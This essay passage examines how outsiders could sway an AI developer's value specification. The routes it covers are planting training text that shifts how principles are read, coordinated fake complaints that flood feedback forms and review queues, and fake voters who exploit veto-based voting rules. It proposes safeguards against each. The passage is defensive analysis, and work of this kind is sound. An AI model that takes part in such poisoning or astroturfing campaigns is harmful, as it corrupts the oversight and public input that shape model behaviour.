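A developer that takes its model's values from a written document still trains the model on web text. The model learns from that text what people usually mean by "fair", "harmful" or "respectful", and uses those meanings to interpret the document. Planted training text could therefore change how a model applies a principle even if the principle's wording stays the same. Nobody has shown a real campaign doing this, and the experiments with planted brand preferences suggest that later training removes much of the effect. A chatbot that searches the web will also keep reading new posts, whatever the document says.

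Public pressure can also affect the people who write an AI's specification. OpenAI lists public feedback as a regular reason for updating the Model Spec, and says many changes have come from feedback forms and published criticism. An organised group could fill in those forms or create the impression of a scandal. Employees also read social media, and might mistake a few thousand coordinated complaints for a change in public opinion.

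Pressure of this kind leads to a change only if a person decides that the change makes sense. Ten thousand copies of a bad argument might persuade nobody at OpenAI, but a program that counts posts would count all ten thousand. The person deciding can also reject a justified complaint if acting on it would cost the company money.

### Letting online opinion raise questions

A developer could use online opinion to find problems but not to decide how to fix them. Suppose thousands of people complain that a chatbot lectures users about alcohol. Software groups the complaints into one issue and passes it to reviewers, who test whether the chatbot does this. If it does, and the right behaviour is disputed, they ask a randomly chosen sample of the public how it should behave. Staff then decide whether to change the written rules, and publish their reasons. The number of complaints never directly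 changes what the model is trained to do.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise worked somewhat like the later stages of this process, in that a recruited sample of people advised and staff decided. OpenAI's published account describes no test with planted participants, so it is unknown how well the exercise would resist an attack.

Fake accounts could still waste the reviewers' time. If reviewers can examine 20 issues a month and there are 20 genuine ones, they can examine them all. If an attacker adds 180 invented issues and the reviewers choose at random, each genuine issue has only a 10% chance of being examined. The developer could reserve half of the places for issues raised by recruited participants, since an attacker can't add to that group by opening accounts. It could also show reviewers the complaints but not how many there were, so that a large campaign would influence them no more than a small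 one.

Anyone online can safely be allowed to raise a question, but a veto, like a vote, needs a reliable list of who is entitled to use it. This is true even if people make the final choice among the options that remain. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies voting rules that only exclude unacceptable options and leave the final choice for later. One of these rules protects minorities by letting a united group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. This is an attractive safeguard when all the voters are genuine, but if 2,000 of 12,000 are fake, the fake voters can block 16 of every 100 options, including some that most real people want.
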